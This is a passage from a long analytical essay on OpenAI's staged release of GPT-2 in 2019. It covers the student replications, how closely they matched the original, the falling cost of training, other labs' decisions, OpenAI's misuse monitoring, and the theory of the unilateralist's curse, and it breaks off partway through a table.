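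One could also argue in the students' defense that nobody would believe the copying was easy until someone had done it, and that outsiders needed the weights to check the result. Leahy's case supports this, because the scores he first published had turned out to be unreliable. But Gokaslan and Cohen could have proved the same point without putting the model online, by giving the weights to a few independent researchers, as OpenAI had done with its partners.

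The students gave good evidence that OpenAI could not have kept a model like GPT-2 scarce for long. Six months of scarcity may still have been useful, depending on what OpenAI and others did with the time, which the students did not discuss.

### Attempts to reach OpenAI

Before publishing their post, Gokaslan and Cohen tried several times to contact Radford and his co-authors to clarify details of the model and how OpenAI had evaluated it. They reported that they were "ultimately unsuccessful".

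Leahy had heard from OpenAI almost at once, but he had publicly announced a release date. Gokaslan and Cohen were sending technical questions to the researchers behind a famous paper, who must have been getting a lot of them. They do not mention telling OpenAI that they meant to publish, so the company may not have known of their plans when it ignored their questions.

This lends some support to Leahy's defender on LessWrong, who guessed that OpenAI would ignore a private email from a student. But an email that began with a plan to release the weights would have been more likely to get a reply.

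In a footnote to its August post, OpenAI also complained that it was hard to talk to other groups about unreleased models, partly because it was unclear whom to approach in each organisation. Solaiman and colleagues added that they had been largely unable to find out how far other replication efforts had got, so it was a mistake to leave questions from Brown unanswered. A reply might not have changed the students' minds, but it would have given OpenAI a chance to make the argument from precedent that Leahy had found convincing. The two sides did eventually make contact, since Solaiman and colleagues thanked Cohen, Gokaslan and Leahy for their feedback in the November version of the report.

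### Headlines and incident databases

The press mostly told a story of clever students beating a cautious company. Wired's headline was "OpenAI Said Its Code Was Risky. Two Grads Re-Created It Anyway", although OpenAI was worried about what people could do with the trained model. The New Economy's *AI program that can imitate Shakespeare replicated by two graduates* went further, claiming that OpenAI had thought its decision "watertight" and had not foreseen a copy. This is wrong, because OpenAI had allowed for copies in its own February forecast.

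The Brown model was probably not one of the replications that OpenAI already knew about, although IFLScience described it as one. OpenAI was counting groups it had spoken to, and Gokaslan and Cohen had been unable to get an answer from OpenAI.

Researchers were more divided. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), published a week after the Brown release, Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that staged release had been much use for work that was "very easily replicable". But she thought it might set a useful precedent, because people would now see it as an option. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark of OpenAI answered that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody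 had to create them where none existed. Clark and Huyen were both defending the delay as a precedent for later models. The copy does not refute that defence, but it means the precedent includes someone else cutting the delay short.

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, later included the case in ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI. PromptRiskDB's *GPT-2 Model Replication*, which draws on MITRE's data, describes the case as an "exercise" in five steps. It classifies the researchers' ordinary work as parts of an attack, with obtaining Grover and rebuilding the dataset listed as "resource development" and training the model as "attack staging".

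*GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), files the same events under "model theft". The label fits badly because Gokaslan and Cohen took nothing from OpenAI's computers and worked from a paper, a tokenizer and code that their owners had chosen to publish. There was also no flaw for OpenAI to repair. PromptRiskDB normally links its cases to catalogued software vulnerabilities, but it lists none for this case.

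AVID's entry concludes that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have copied GPT-2 and used it for harm before defenders were ready. That is a fair reading of the replication, and more careful than the students' own claim about overwhelming numbers, because it specifies the skill and computing power required. But the entry warns only about what an attacker might have built, and from 22 August 2019 an attacker could download the Brown model instead.

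### What lasted was the dataset

Cohen and Gokaslan made their case again in a 2020 article for XRDS, the student magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, presenting OpenGPT-2 as open research meant to counter the misuse of machine learning. By then OpenAI had released the original, so there was little reason to prefer the copy. The copy had been trained on a different dataset, because OpenAI never published WebText in full.

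Facebook was an early user of OpenWebText. *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral*, an April 2023 article from Brown University, lists Facebook's language model RoBERTa among the systems the dataset helped to develop. OpenAI then built its detector for GPT-2's output on top of RoBERTa, as it described in its November 2019 post. OpenAI's effort to limit misuse of GPT-2 therefore depended partly on a dataset that students had made to get around the company's restrictions.

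For years nobody knew how widely OpenWebText was used, because Gokaslan and Cohen hosted it on Google Drive and did not count downloads. After someone uploaded it to Hugging Face, it was the most downloaded of about 20,000 datasets there from February into April 2023, peaking at roughly 1.2 million downloads in February. These counts include automated and repeated downloads, so the number of people who downloaded it was certainly far smaller. Gokaslan told Brown University that the dataset had become "a de facto industry standard" because OpenAI had never released its own.

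EleutherAI, a research group that Leahy helped to found, extended OpenWebText. Its *OpenWebText2* covers Reddit submissions from 2005 to April 2020 and holds 17.1 million documents, about twice as many as the original. Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024) registered the first version as a dataset for language modelling in *OpenWebText Corpus*, five years after its release.

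## How closely the copies matched, and what a copy costs now

Leahy and the Brown students both described their work as replicating GPT-2, which could mean matching its size, its method or its performance. Both copies matched the largest GPT-2 in size. Neither could fully match its method, because OpenAI had withheld the data and some of the settings. Performance matters most for judging OpenAI's decision, since a large model that writes badly is no more useful to a spammer than the small ones OpenAI had already published.

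Ben Cottier, who later studied how models like GPT-3 spread between developers, counted a model as a replication only if it had an identical architecture, started from random parameters, and scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. He called the 2% threshold somewhat arbitrary, and later added a note that a GPT-3 copy that barely met it was very likely much weaker than GPT-3 overall.

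### Leahy's corrected scores

Cottier's standard, applied to perplexity, would require a copy of the largest GPT-2 to score about 19 or lower on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Leahy's copy scored 43.79.

| Model | WikiText-2 | LAMBADA | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-2 | 18.67 | 8.63 | 36.51 |
| Smallest GPT-2 | 29.41 | 35.13 | 65.85 |
| Best result before GPT-2 | 39.14 | 99.8 | 46.54 |
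| Leahy's copy | 43.79 | 109.47 | 202.29 |

The first and last rows come from Leahy's *Addendum*, and the middle two from Radford and colleagues. Leahy's figures for the largest GPT-2 differ slightly from the 18.34 and 35.76 in OpenAI's paper, probably because someone measured the model again on test text prepared slightly differently.

The base-2 logarithm of a perplexity is the model's average uncertainty in bits, and each extra bit halves the probability it gives to the correct word. On WikiText-2, GPT-2 had about 4.2 bits of uncertainty per word and Leahy's copy about 5.5, so the copy gave the correct word less than half the probability that GPT-2 did, on a geometric average. LAMBADA tests prediction of the last word of a passage, using passages in which a person needs at least 50 tokens of earlier text to guess it. On that test, the copy gave the correct word about one-thirteenth of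 the probability that GPT-2 did, by the same average. The copy may have made poor use of earlier text, which would be odd, since Leahy had favoured long documents in training.

Leahy's copy did worse than the smallest GPT-2 on all three tests, despite having more than twelve times the parameters. It also did worse than the records set before GPT-2. That comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier record-holding models on WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank had trained on text from those collections, while Leahy used general web pages.

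### How the first evaluation went wrong

Leahy's first scores were unreliable partly because he had mixed his training and test data. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he wrote that he had trained on every document longer than 512 tokens but had forgotten to include the test portion of the shorter ones. This left him some text that the model had never seen, though none of it came from documents longer than 512 tokens.

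His code for calculating the scores was also faulty. He did not specify the error, but perplexity is easy to get badly wrong. GPT-2 predicts tokens, whereas the published scores are per word, so dividing by the number of tokens gives a much lower figure for the same predictions. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) reports that GPT-2's tokenizer averages about 0.75 words per token. At that rate, a perplexity of 43.79 per word becomes about 17 per token, which would make the copy look slightly better than the original GPT-2, at 18.67.

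His sample texts came from a half-trained version of the model, which probably made the copy look worse than it was. Not all of his errors made the copy look better, which fits his explanation that he had rushed.

Leahy was too optimistic about how easily the faults in the model itself could be fixed. He warned in *GPT2*, the notes that accompany his code, that he had not matched the original's full performance, did not know why, and had found no bug that would explain it. His copy of the smallest GPT-2 was also weaker than OpenAI's. A fault in the code or data shared by both copies could explain this, but he had probably trained the small one for less time than OpenAI had. Once OpenAI released its largest model, Leahy put his own 1.5-billion-parameter model online and labelled it "inferior".

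### How good OpenGPT-2 was

Gokaslan and Cohen claimed much more for their model, reporting in *OpenGPT-2* "similar perplexities over most datasets" and writing that two students could replicate "many of the results" in OpenAI's paper. Neither claim rules out that the copy did worse on some tests.

It is also unclear how close "similar" was, because perplexity depends on how the tester prepares the text. Many standard test sets have odd formatting, such as punctuation split off from words and a marker in place of every rare word. Radford and colleagues wrote small programs called de-tokenizers to undo as much of this as possible, which lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. The Brown students had asked OpenAI for details of its evaluation and got no answer, so they may have prepared the text differently.

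A difference of that size matters because the largest GPT-2 beat the next largest, the 774-million-parameter model, by only 4.6 points on WikiText-103 and by about the same on Penn Treebank. A copy whose scores were uncertain by several points could have been as good as the largest GPT-2, or only as good as the 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had published two days earlier. In the second case, the students' release would have given the public very little new.

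The claim seems to rest on the students' own measurements, and Leahy's first results are a reason to be cautious about such measurements. But there is better reason to believe the students, because they used training settings that had already worked for Grover and published the weights along with the claim, so anyone who doubted it could run the tests. OpenGPT-2 was very probably a far better copy than Leahy's. It is less certain that it fully equalled the original, or that the first public equivalent took 189 days to appear.

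Even identical perplexities would not have made the two models equally useful. Thomas trained 14 models with the same basic design as the smallest GPT-2. The best had a perplexity of about 30.5 per token on unseen web text, compared with 33.1 for OpenAI's model. Thomas then trained all of these models and OpenAI's further on the same set of instructions and answers, and had GPT-5.5 mark their replies to new instructions out of 100. OpenAI's model scored 26.7, Thomas's model with the best perplexity scored 19.3, and none of the 14 scored above 20.7. OpenAI's model stayed ahead when Thomas repeated the test.

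Thomas's models had an advantage in the perplexity test because they were larger, with about 163 million parameters to OpenAI's 124 million, and had trained on text from the same collection as the test. Thomas suspects that OpenAI's model did better with instructions because it had trained for longer or on better text. Nobody outside OpenAI can fully check whether the text was better, because the company never published WebText. If a gap like this can persist in 2026, when far more is known about training, there could easily have been one between GPT-2 and the Brown copy.

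### What OpenAI's omissions were worth

Leahy had enough hardware and most of the recipe, but his model was still worse than the smallest GPT-2. He blamed differences in his training setup and settings, and called this "an unfortunate reality to anyone familiar with reproducing deep learning papers". OpenAI therefore gained some protection against copying by leaving out details. If it had published them, a good copy might have been online on 1 July, provided Leahy had still chosen to release it.

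Withholding details gave only partial protection, because it just makes each attempt less likely to succeed. If a training run costs *c* and has a chance *p* of producing a good copy, someone who keeps trying can expect to spend *c/p*. Suppose that missing details cut the chance to one in four. At $43,000 a run, the expected bill is $172,000, enough to stop most people who have to pay it themselves. At $50 a run, it is $200. The formula assumes that people learn nothing from their failures, so the real bill would usually be lower. The students improved their chances by borrowing Grover's settings, and the price of a run has fallen sharply since then.

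### From $43,000 to about $40

Much of the public record of that drop in cost comes from Karpathy, who has repeatedly rebuilt GPT-2 cheaply. In May 2024 he trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). He used llm.c, his compact training program written in the C language and CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Two months later he used it to train the full-sized model. In October 2025 he released nanochat, a small set of programs for building a chatbot from scratch, and he and other contributors have been speeding it up since.

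| Date | Project | Hardware | Hours | Cost | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original | 32 TPU v3 units | 168 | $43,000 | |
| July 2024 | llm.c | 8 H100 chips | 24 | $672 | Same size, limited tests |
| October 2025 | nanochat | 8 H100 chips | 12 | about $290 | Slightly better performance |
| 29 January 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 chips | 3.04 | $73 | CORE score |
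| 3 March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 chips | 2.02 | $48 | CORE score |
| 9 March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 chips | 1.80 | about $43 | CORE score |
| 14 March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 chips | 1.65 | about $40 | CORE score |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and a machine with eight of them rents for about $24 an hour. The figures marked "about" are that price multiplied by the hours. The 2024 run appears in Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), a summary of Karpathy's post, and the 12-hour run in Willison (2025), in *nanochat*. The 2026 runs up to 9 March come from nanochat's *Leaderboard*, and the last run comes from RepoPilot, a site that summarises code projects. In the project's guide, Karpathy (2025), in *nanochat*, put the cost of the two-hour run closer to $15 on interruptible machines.

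All these prices are for one successful run. They leave out earlier failed experiments, both Karpathy's and OpenAI's, and the work of collecting text. That work has become much easier. Leahy paid about €500 in computing charges to download and process his dataset, whereas someone starting now can download a cleaned one. The newer datasets may also be better. *Reproducing GPT2 125M* (suzyahyah, 2025) reports better test results from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, than from OpenWebText.

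In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy (2026) attributed the savings to better chips, software, training methods and data. Muon, a newer optimiser, replaced Adam for most of the parameters. Switching to ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, accounted for most of the drop in training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Karpathy had already tried several other datasets, and each had made the results worse. An AI research agent working on its own found the improvements that cut the time to 1.80 hours. It tested them on a model with only 12 layers, and they also worked on the larger one.

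These runs did not all replicate GPT-2 in the same sense. The llm.c model had the original's 1,558 million parameters, but Karpathy warned that his program was not yet perfectly tuned and that his tests were not comprehensive. With nanochat he tried to match only GPT-2's performance, not its size or method. The January model had 24 layers, compared with 48 in the largest GPT-2, and used a different optimiser and an architecture with many changes. It would not count as a replication by Cottier's definition, though that hardly matters to someone who wants a model that works as well as GPT-2.

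Nanochat uses the CORE score to judge whether a model has caught up with GPT-2. The score combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning on a scale from 0 for random guessing to 1 for perfect answers, and the largest GPT-2 gets 0.2565. Results are noisy. When Karpathy ran the two-hour recipe seven times, three of the models scored below GPT-2, and the average was 0.2571, effectively a tie. The recipe of 9 March averaged 0.2690 over five runs, so about $43 is the safer figure for a model that beats GPT-2 on CORE. Given Thomas's results, such a model may not be better at everything else.

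Karpathy calculated that the cost of training a GPT-2 had fallen by about 60% a year, but the rate varied. The cost roughly halved each year from 2019 to July 2024, then fell by a factor of nine over the next year and a half, partly because nanochat could use a different design. Even at the slower rate, the cost of a copy would have fallen by about two fifths during the nine months in which OpenAI withheld its largest model.

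## Other groups able to build GPT-2, and what OpenAI observed

Many companies and university groups could afford to train GPT-2 in 2019, at about $43,000 a run, and several built similar models. OpenAI said that by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it did not name them or define replication, so the count may include weak copies such as Leahy's. CSET also counts several successful replications that year, "in whole or in part".

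The count is also biased, because it covers only groups that talked to OpenAI, and those were probably the most sympathetic to its caution. OpenAI therefore knew least about the groups most likely to end the delay. According to Shevlane, the Grover team did not contact OpenAI before its first release, and neither the Brown students nor the makers of a later model at Salesforce discussed their plans with OpenAI's policy team.

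### Who held back and who published

These are the main cases from 2019, including the two student projects:

| Group | Date | Largest model | Weights of that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | May | Size not stated | Withheld |
| Grover team | Late May | Similar to the largest GPT-2 | On request, then public in September |
| Leahy | 6 June | 1.5 billion | Withheld until November |
| Facebook and Harvard | June | 1.4 billion | Withheld |
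| AI21 Labs | August | Size not stated | Withheld; a 345-million version available |
| Nvidia | August | 8.3 billion | Withheld |
| Brown students | 22 August | 1.5 billion | Public |
| Salesforce | September | 1.63 billion | Public |

Few of the groups that held back did so because they thought the model was dangerous. Hugging Face trained its own GPT-2 soon after the announcement and wrote in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. Someone at the company told Shevlane that releasing first would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work Hugging Face had borrowed from heavily, and that the company expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway. AI21 Labs, an Israeli AI company, thought people were exaggerating the fake-news risk and doubted that anyone could suppress text generation. It still followed OpenAI's lead, out of respect for colleagues "who have thought hard about these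 issues".

Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 on 512 of its own chips. Nvidia's *MegatronLM* called larger language models "dramatically more useful" for tasks such as completing articles, but the company did not release the weights. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity. Nvidia did publish the training code, which suited its business of selling the chips the code runs on. The code made it easier for others to train a similar model, and Gokaslan thought that a high-school student with the code and enough money could do so.

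Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, credited OpenAI's example with influencing Hugging Face and the Grover team. That seems right, but the influence worked mainly through courtesy and fear of criticism. Those are enough reason to wait a few months for an expected release, but they would probably have weakened if OpenAI had said it would never publish. The restraint of 2019 is therefore weak evidence of how the field would respond if a lab withheld a model for a long time or permanently.

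Shevlane argues that companies find it easier than universities to hold a model back, because company managers can block a paper and company lawyers, policy staff and press officers worry about risky releases. Nvidia and Facebook fit this pattern, but Salesforce, a business-software company, published the full weights of its model, CTRL, after consulting its ethics advisers and the Partnership on AI.

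CTRL has 1.63 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-2 (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019, *CTRL*). Users steer it with "control codes" that set a style or subject, such as a horror story or a product review. Some researchers had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to a propagandist, and CTRL weakened that argument. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* called CTRL the largest language model anyone had publicly released. Like the Brown students, Salesforce argued that defenders needed such models. The licence came with a request not to use CTRL for violence or hate, but the CTRL paper admits that the request had no legal force.

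### Whether Grover or OpenGPT-2 came first

Grover is the only serious candidate besides OpenGPT-2 for the first public equivalent of GPT-2. Its developers started in April 2019 and finished in late May. Their largest version, Grover-Mega, was about the same size as the largest GPT-2. They immediately published the smaller versions and the training code. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers, the lead author, put the cost of training Grover-Mega at $35,000 and reported that the team had given its weights to more than 30 research groups. Screening was light; Zellers told Shevlane that he searched for each applicant's name on Google and that a university email address might help.

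Anyone could download Grover-Mega starting on 17 September, 26 days after the Brown release of OpenGPT-2. OpenGPT-2 was therefore the first model of roughly this size and quality available to the public.

| Event | Date in 2019 | Days after 14 February |
|---|---|---|
| Leahy announces his copy | 6 June | 112 |
| Gokaslan and Cohen publish OpenGPT-2 | 22 August | 189 |
| The Grover team publishes Grover-Mega | 17 September | 215 |
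| OpenAI publishes the largest GPT-2 | 5 November | 264 |

The first figure measures the time until someone built a model of the right size, not until the public could get one. The second depends on how good OpenGPT-2 was. Shevlane compared the students' reported perplexities with OpenAI's and found that they were generally slightly worse than those of the largest GPT-2 but better than those of the 774-million-parameter model. Anyone who distrusts the students' own measurements can count to the September releases of Grover-Mega and CTRL instead, which changes the second figure by less than a month.

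How well those two models match GPT-2 depends on what they are used for. Grover was trained only on news, and Solaiman and colleagues thought it produced believable articles more reliably than GPT-2, while GPT-2's broader training might make it easier to misuse in other ways. Grover may therefore have been the better tool for mass-producing fake news.

Shevlane calls the staged release "a partial success" that kept a similar model from malicious users for about four to seven months. The lower figure makes sense if Grover is counted as available from the start, since a dishonest applicant could probably have got past Zellers's checks. In May the Grover team also published detectors of every size, each adapted from the generator of the same size, and Shevlane asks whether an attacker could have turned one back into a generator. If that was feasible, the public had most of Grover-Mega three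 months before OpenGPT-2 was released.

### Google's free chips

Google had lent the chips for both student copies. Leahy's 2019 account suggests that Google did not know what he was building, but he later told Shevlane that it did. His first chips lacked the memory for a model the size of GPT-2, and he had "basically given up" when Google's team emailed him for feedback. He replied that he was trying to make GPT-2 and would need a full pod, and they offered him one.

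Gokaslan and Cohen first applied through the programme's website without success, then found someone at Brown who knew the head of the team. By the time Google helped them, its staff had seen how much attention Leahy attracted. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google was happy to help but asked them to release the model quietly, because it did not want the press writing about Google handing out "dangerous compute".

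The loan was also much bigger than the $50,000 in the students' post, which was the price of one training run. They used about $500,000 of free computing to train ten models, varying the method slightly each time, and the first model was the best. Their post originally gave the larger figure, but they soon removed it as misleading because most of the computing had been wasted. Gokaslan thought a patient person could train the model for under $10,000 by letting a single run take more than a month.

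Gokaslan thought Google had commercial reasons for this generosity to students. Code for training a large model suits one kind of chip, and people who build on that code tend to stay with the same supplier. For a while it was much easier to train a GPT-2 on Google's TPUs than on Nvidia's chips, and Google wanted published work that showed this. Nvidia released its own training code in August, partly in response. Meanwhile, researchers in another part of Google were becoming more cautious. In January 2020 they announced a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters and withheld its weights, citing safety among their reasons.

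Google could therefore have delayed both copies by saying no. Leahy would have stopped. The Brown students could have turned to a friend at a start-up with unused Google credits, but they could not have done ten training runs and might well have finished later. OpenAI would still have gained little, because CTRL and Grover-Mega appeared in September. Those models also ran on Google's chips, but to stop them Google would have had to turn away a large company and a well-known research institute. Solaiman and colleagues ended their report with three recommendations, on weighing trade-offs, sharing models for risk analysis and communicating between organisations, none of which concerned chip suppliers.

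### What OpenAI learned while it waited

While OpenAI withheld the larger models, its staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues reported that people there discussed misusing GPT-2 and a few had explicit plans, but nobody seemed to have written code or instructions. The discussion had declined by mid-May. The participants showed little understanding of machine learning, and OpenAI attributed their interest to the press coverage in February.

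This kind of monitoring finds unskilled people who plan in public. Someone already using the model to write spam would have had no reason to mention it on a forum. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not easily observe sophisticated criminals or state-backed groups, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

Searching for generated text would not have helped much. OpenAI's best detector was about 95% accurate on output from the largest model, but the company had estimated in August that a practical detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million posts people write. The lack of observed misuse is therefore partly due to the difficulty of detecting it.

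Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's partners, showed that GPT-2 could be misused. They trained it further on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models produced propaganda that mostly matched the ideology they were trained on, though some of it contradicted itself within a page.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain made the best measurement of what the withheld model added. OpenAI generated 300 news stories with each of its three larger models, all from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other unrelated text, but nobody picked out the best stories. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up the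 three ratings and converted the total to a scale of 1 to 10.

| Model | Average credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The medium model scored significantly lower than the two larger models. The 0.19 gap between those two was not statistically significant. Assuming the rescaling was linear, the gap equals about one reader in five giving one extra point on one of the three questions. OpenAI wrote that this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model.

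It was reasonable for OpenAI to use this result, but OpenAI relied on it rather heavily. Kreps and McCain expected that a larger sample would make the difference significant. The largest model also received more top ratings, with 19 readers giving it full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. A propagandist who can generate hundreds of stories and keep the best cares more about the quality of those few than about the average. The test used only one news event, and it ran the models one after another, so the groups of readers may have differed in other ways.

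OpenAI was also comparing the withheld model with one it had published itself. The largest model scored 0.84 points higher than the medium one. A developer that always compares its next release with its last can go from the smallest model to the largest in steps that each look minor. In August, in the same post that announced the release of the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI had written that earlier Cornell results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

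OpenAI gave other reasons for the final release, including useful applications such as writing aids and code completion, and the full model's value for research on detection. A senior member of the company admitted to Shevlane that the number of similar models in circulation had also contributed. That reason is the most convincing, because by November anyone could download OpenGPT-2, Grover-Mega or CTRL, so withholding the original protected very little.

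The delay gave OpenAI time to commission some substantive research before publishing the model. It could have commissioned the same studies afterward, but then the results could not have affected its decision. The results gave OpenAI no reason to change its plans.

### Why quiet forums do not settle the question

By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. One explanation is that GPT-2 was close to harmless because its text was too unreliable to be useful to spammers, in which case the delay protected nobody. Another is that the delay worked because the people who were excited in February could get only the smallest model, and had lost interest by the time a good one was available. The decline in forum discussion by mid-May is consistent with both explanations.

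Bayes' rule shows why the observation is so little help in choosing between them:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{quiet})}{P(\text{delay worked}\mid\text{quiet})}=\frac{P(\text{quiet}\mid\text{harmless})}{P(\text{quiet}\mid\text{delay worked})}\times\frac{P(\text{harmless})}{P(\text{delay worked})}$$

The last fraction is the ratio of the two explanations' probabilities before anyone looked at the forums. If each explanation made quiet forums 90% likely, the middle fraction equals 1, and seeing quiet forums should not change anyone's opinion. The forums would also look quiet if skilled groups were misusing the model out of sight.

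A proper test would compare 2019 with a version of it in which OpenAI published everything in February. The nearest substitute is the 75 days between OpenGPT-2 and OpenAI's own release, when the public had a similar model and OpenAI still saw no misuse. This is evidence against the idea that many capable spammers were waiting for the weights, but weaker evidence against the idea that people had lost interest during the delay. The period was also short for this purpose, because Solaiman and colleagues thought that building a language model into a working spam or disinformation operation would be slow.

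Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 375* that every misuse on OpenAI's 2019 list had since happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later. He also thought the effects had so far been less serious than OpenAI had feared. In his view, the most disruptive use of language models was one OpenAI had not listed, filling the web with low-grade text to make money. If he is right, GPT-2 was too weak for the uses OpenAI had in mind, and the delay prevented little harm. Clark offers impressions rather than measurements, but he had helped lead the decision and had no obvious reason to belittle it.

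Clark attributed part of the error to how he and his colleagues had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the model, although very few organisations had OpenAI's skills. Misuse spread only once there were products that anyone could use, such as ChatGPT. The 2019 report had come closer to predicting this than the original announcement, because it warned that an easy public interface could put the technology in unskilled hands, and that nobody could say when. Clark also regretted that OpenAI had run so few experiments to support its list of possible misuses. For example, it had tested fake news articles on readers, but had not tested impersonation.

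He also suspected that withholding GPT-2 had backfired by provoking people to build and publish their own versions, and he named CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover. This is plausible for the students, since Gokaslan and Cohen wanted to show that OpenAI's strategy was futile, and Leahy told Shevlane that putting something off limits makes it more enticing. It is less convincing for CTRL, which Salesforce built to make text generation easier to steer. The withholding also discouraged Hugging Face, AI21 Labs and probably Nvidia from publishing models they already had. Even if it did provoke extra copies, the first of them reached the public 189 days later than the original would have if OpenAI had released it in February.

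Clark's last objection was that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. He assumed that GPT-2 had cost $100,000 to train in 2019, double a public estimate, and put the cost five years later at no more than $500. His objection is a strong argument against trying to keep a model like GPT-2 scarce permanently, but OpenAI had only tried to do so for some months.

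## Why one release is enough: the theory of unilateral action

Once two students published their copy of GPT-2 in August 2019, it no longer mattered that every other group with a copy had held back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg had described this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), where they coined the term "unilateralist's curse". When well-meaning people disagree about an act that any one of them can carry out, the person who thinks most highly of it decides for everybody. The term came up in the dispute over Leahy's conduct.

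Of the historical examples in "The Unilateralist's Curse", the hydrogen bomb is the closest to GPT-2. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the Progressive, an American magazine, believed that the secrecy shut the public out of nuclear policy, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to judge that decision. They are more confident that Thomas Austin, a landowner, was wrong to bring a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

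### The most optimistic judge decides

In the model, an act has a true value, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Each of *n* agents estimates that value with some random error, and acts if the estimate comes out above zero. The errors are as likely to be too low as too high, and no agent's error depends on another's. If *p* is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful act for a good one, all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

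$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose that releasing a model would be harmful, and that each group able to release it has an independent 20% chance of wrongly deciding to do so. Although each group is right 80% of the time, the chance that at least one releases the model is 67% with five groups and 89% with ten.

*p* depends on how harmful the act is compared with the usual error in judging it. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the harm equals one standard deviation, *p* is about 0.16, and there is a 58% chance that at least one of five agents will act. If the harm is three times as large, that chance falls below 1%, because hardly anyone would mistake the act for a beneficial one. The curse is worst for moderately harmful acts, about which sensible people disagree. If releasing GPT-2 was harmful at all, it was probably an act of this kind.

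This can happen even if no one is biased or selfish. As the number of agents making independent estimates grows, the average estimate gets more accurate, but the highest one tends to be further off. It is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high among five agents and 1.54 among ten. Excessive caution does much less damage, because a good release is prevented only if every agent wrongly rejects it. If five agents each make this mistake with probability 0.2, the chance that they all do is about 1 in 3,000.

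### Remedies, and which of them Leahy used

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. One way to do this is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Leahy's public call for objections was close to this.

People often still disagree after a full discussion of the evidence, as Leahy and OpenAI did. Sharing evidence also works only among people who can find one another.

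Leahy's next step fits a different remedy, which the philosophers call moral deference. Someone who defers keeps their own opinion of the act but lets the group decide whether to do it, or in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought". Leahy gave way but kept most of his views on GPT-2.

People who agree to defer need a rule about whom to defer to. In the model, almost any rule works, even letting the tallest person decide, because a single person's estimate is no more likely to be too high than too low. More serious options are to follow existing laws and customs or to take a majority vote. If people cannot communicate, each can imagine the vote and act only if they expect a majority to favor acting. A group can also agree to wait while it works out a procedure. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could settle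 some guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following February.

It is hard to say who should have voted on whether to release GPT-2. A vote among the groups with a copy would have excluded everyone who had decided not to build one because they thought it was a bad idea. It would also have excluded the public, who would have had to live with the result. Bostrom and his co-authors raise both problems and leave them open.

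The remaining remedy requires no communication. It comes from auctions, where the winner of an item of uncertain value tends to be whoever overestimated it most. Experienced bidders know this and bid less than they think the item is worth. Someone thinking of releasing a model can make a similar correction by assuming that everyone else has declined to release it, since their own choice only matters in that case.

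*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on LessWrong, works this out for agents who each get a yes-or-no impression of an act. Let *a* be the chance that an impression is right, and suppose that the act is equally likely to be good or bad beforehand. An agent with a favourable impression, who takes the silence of the other *n* − 1 agents to mean that they all had unfavourable ones, should put the chance that the act is good at

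$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{n-2}}$$

With five agents who are each right 75% of the time, this is 1 in 28, so the agent should stay silent. But the others can follow the same reasoning. If they would all stay silent whatever their impressions, their silence is not evidence, and the agent can rely only on its own opinion. The stable solution is for each agent to act on a favourable impression only some of the time, or about 15% of the time with 15 agents of the same accuracy.

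The essay's formulas give these results for 15 groups deciding whether to release a model:

| How the groups decide | A harmful release goes ahead | A good release never happens |
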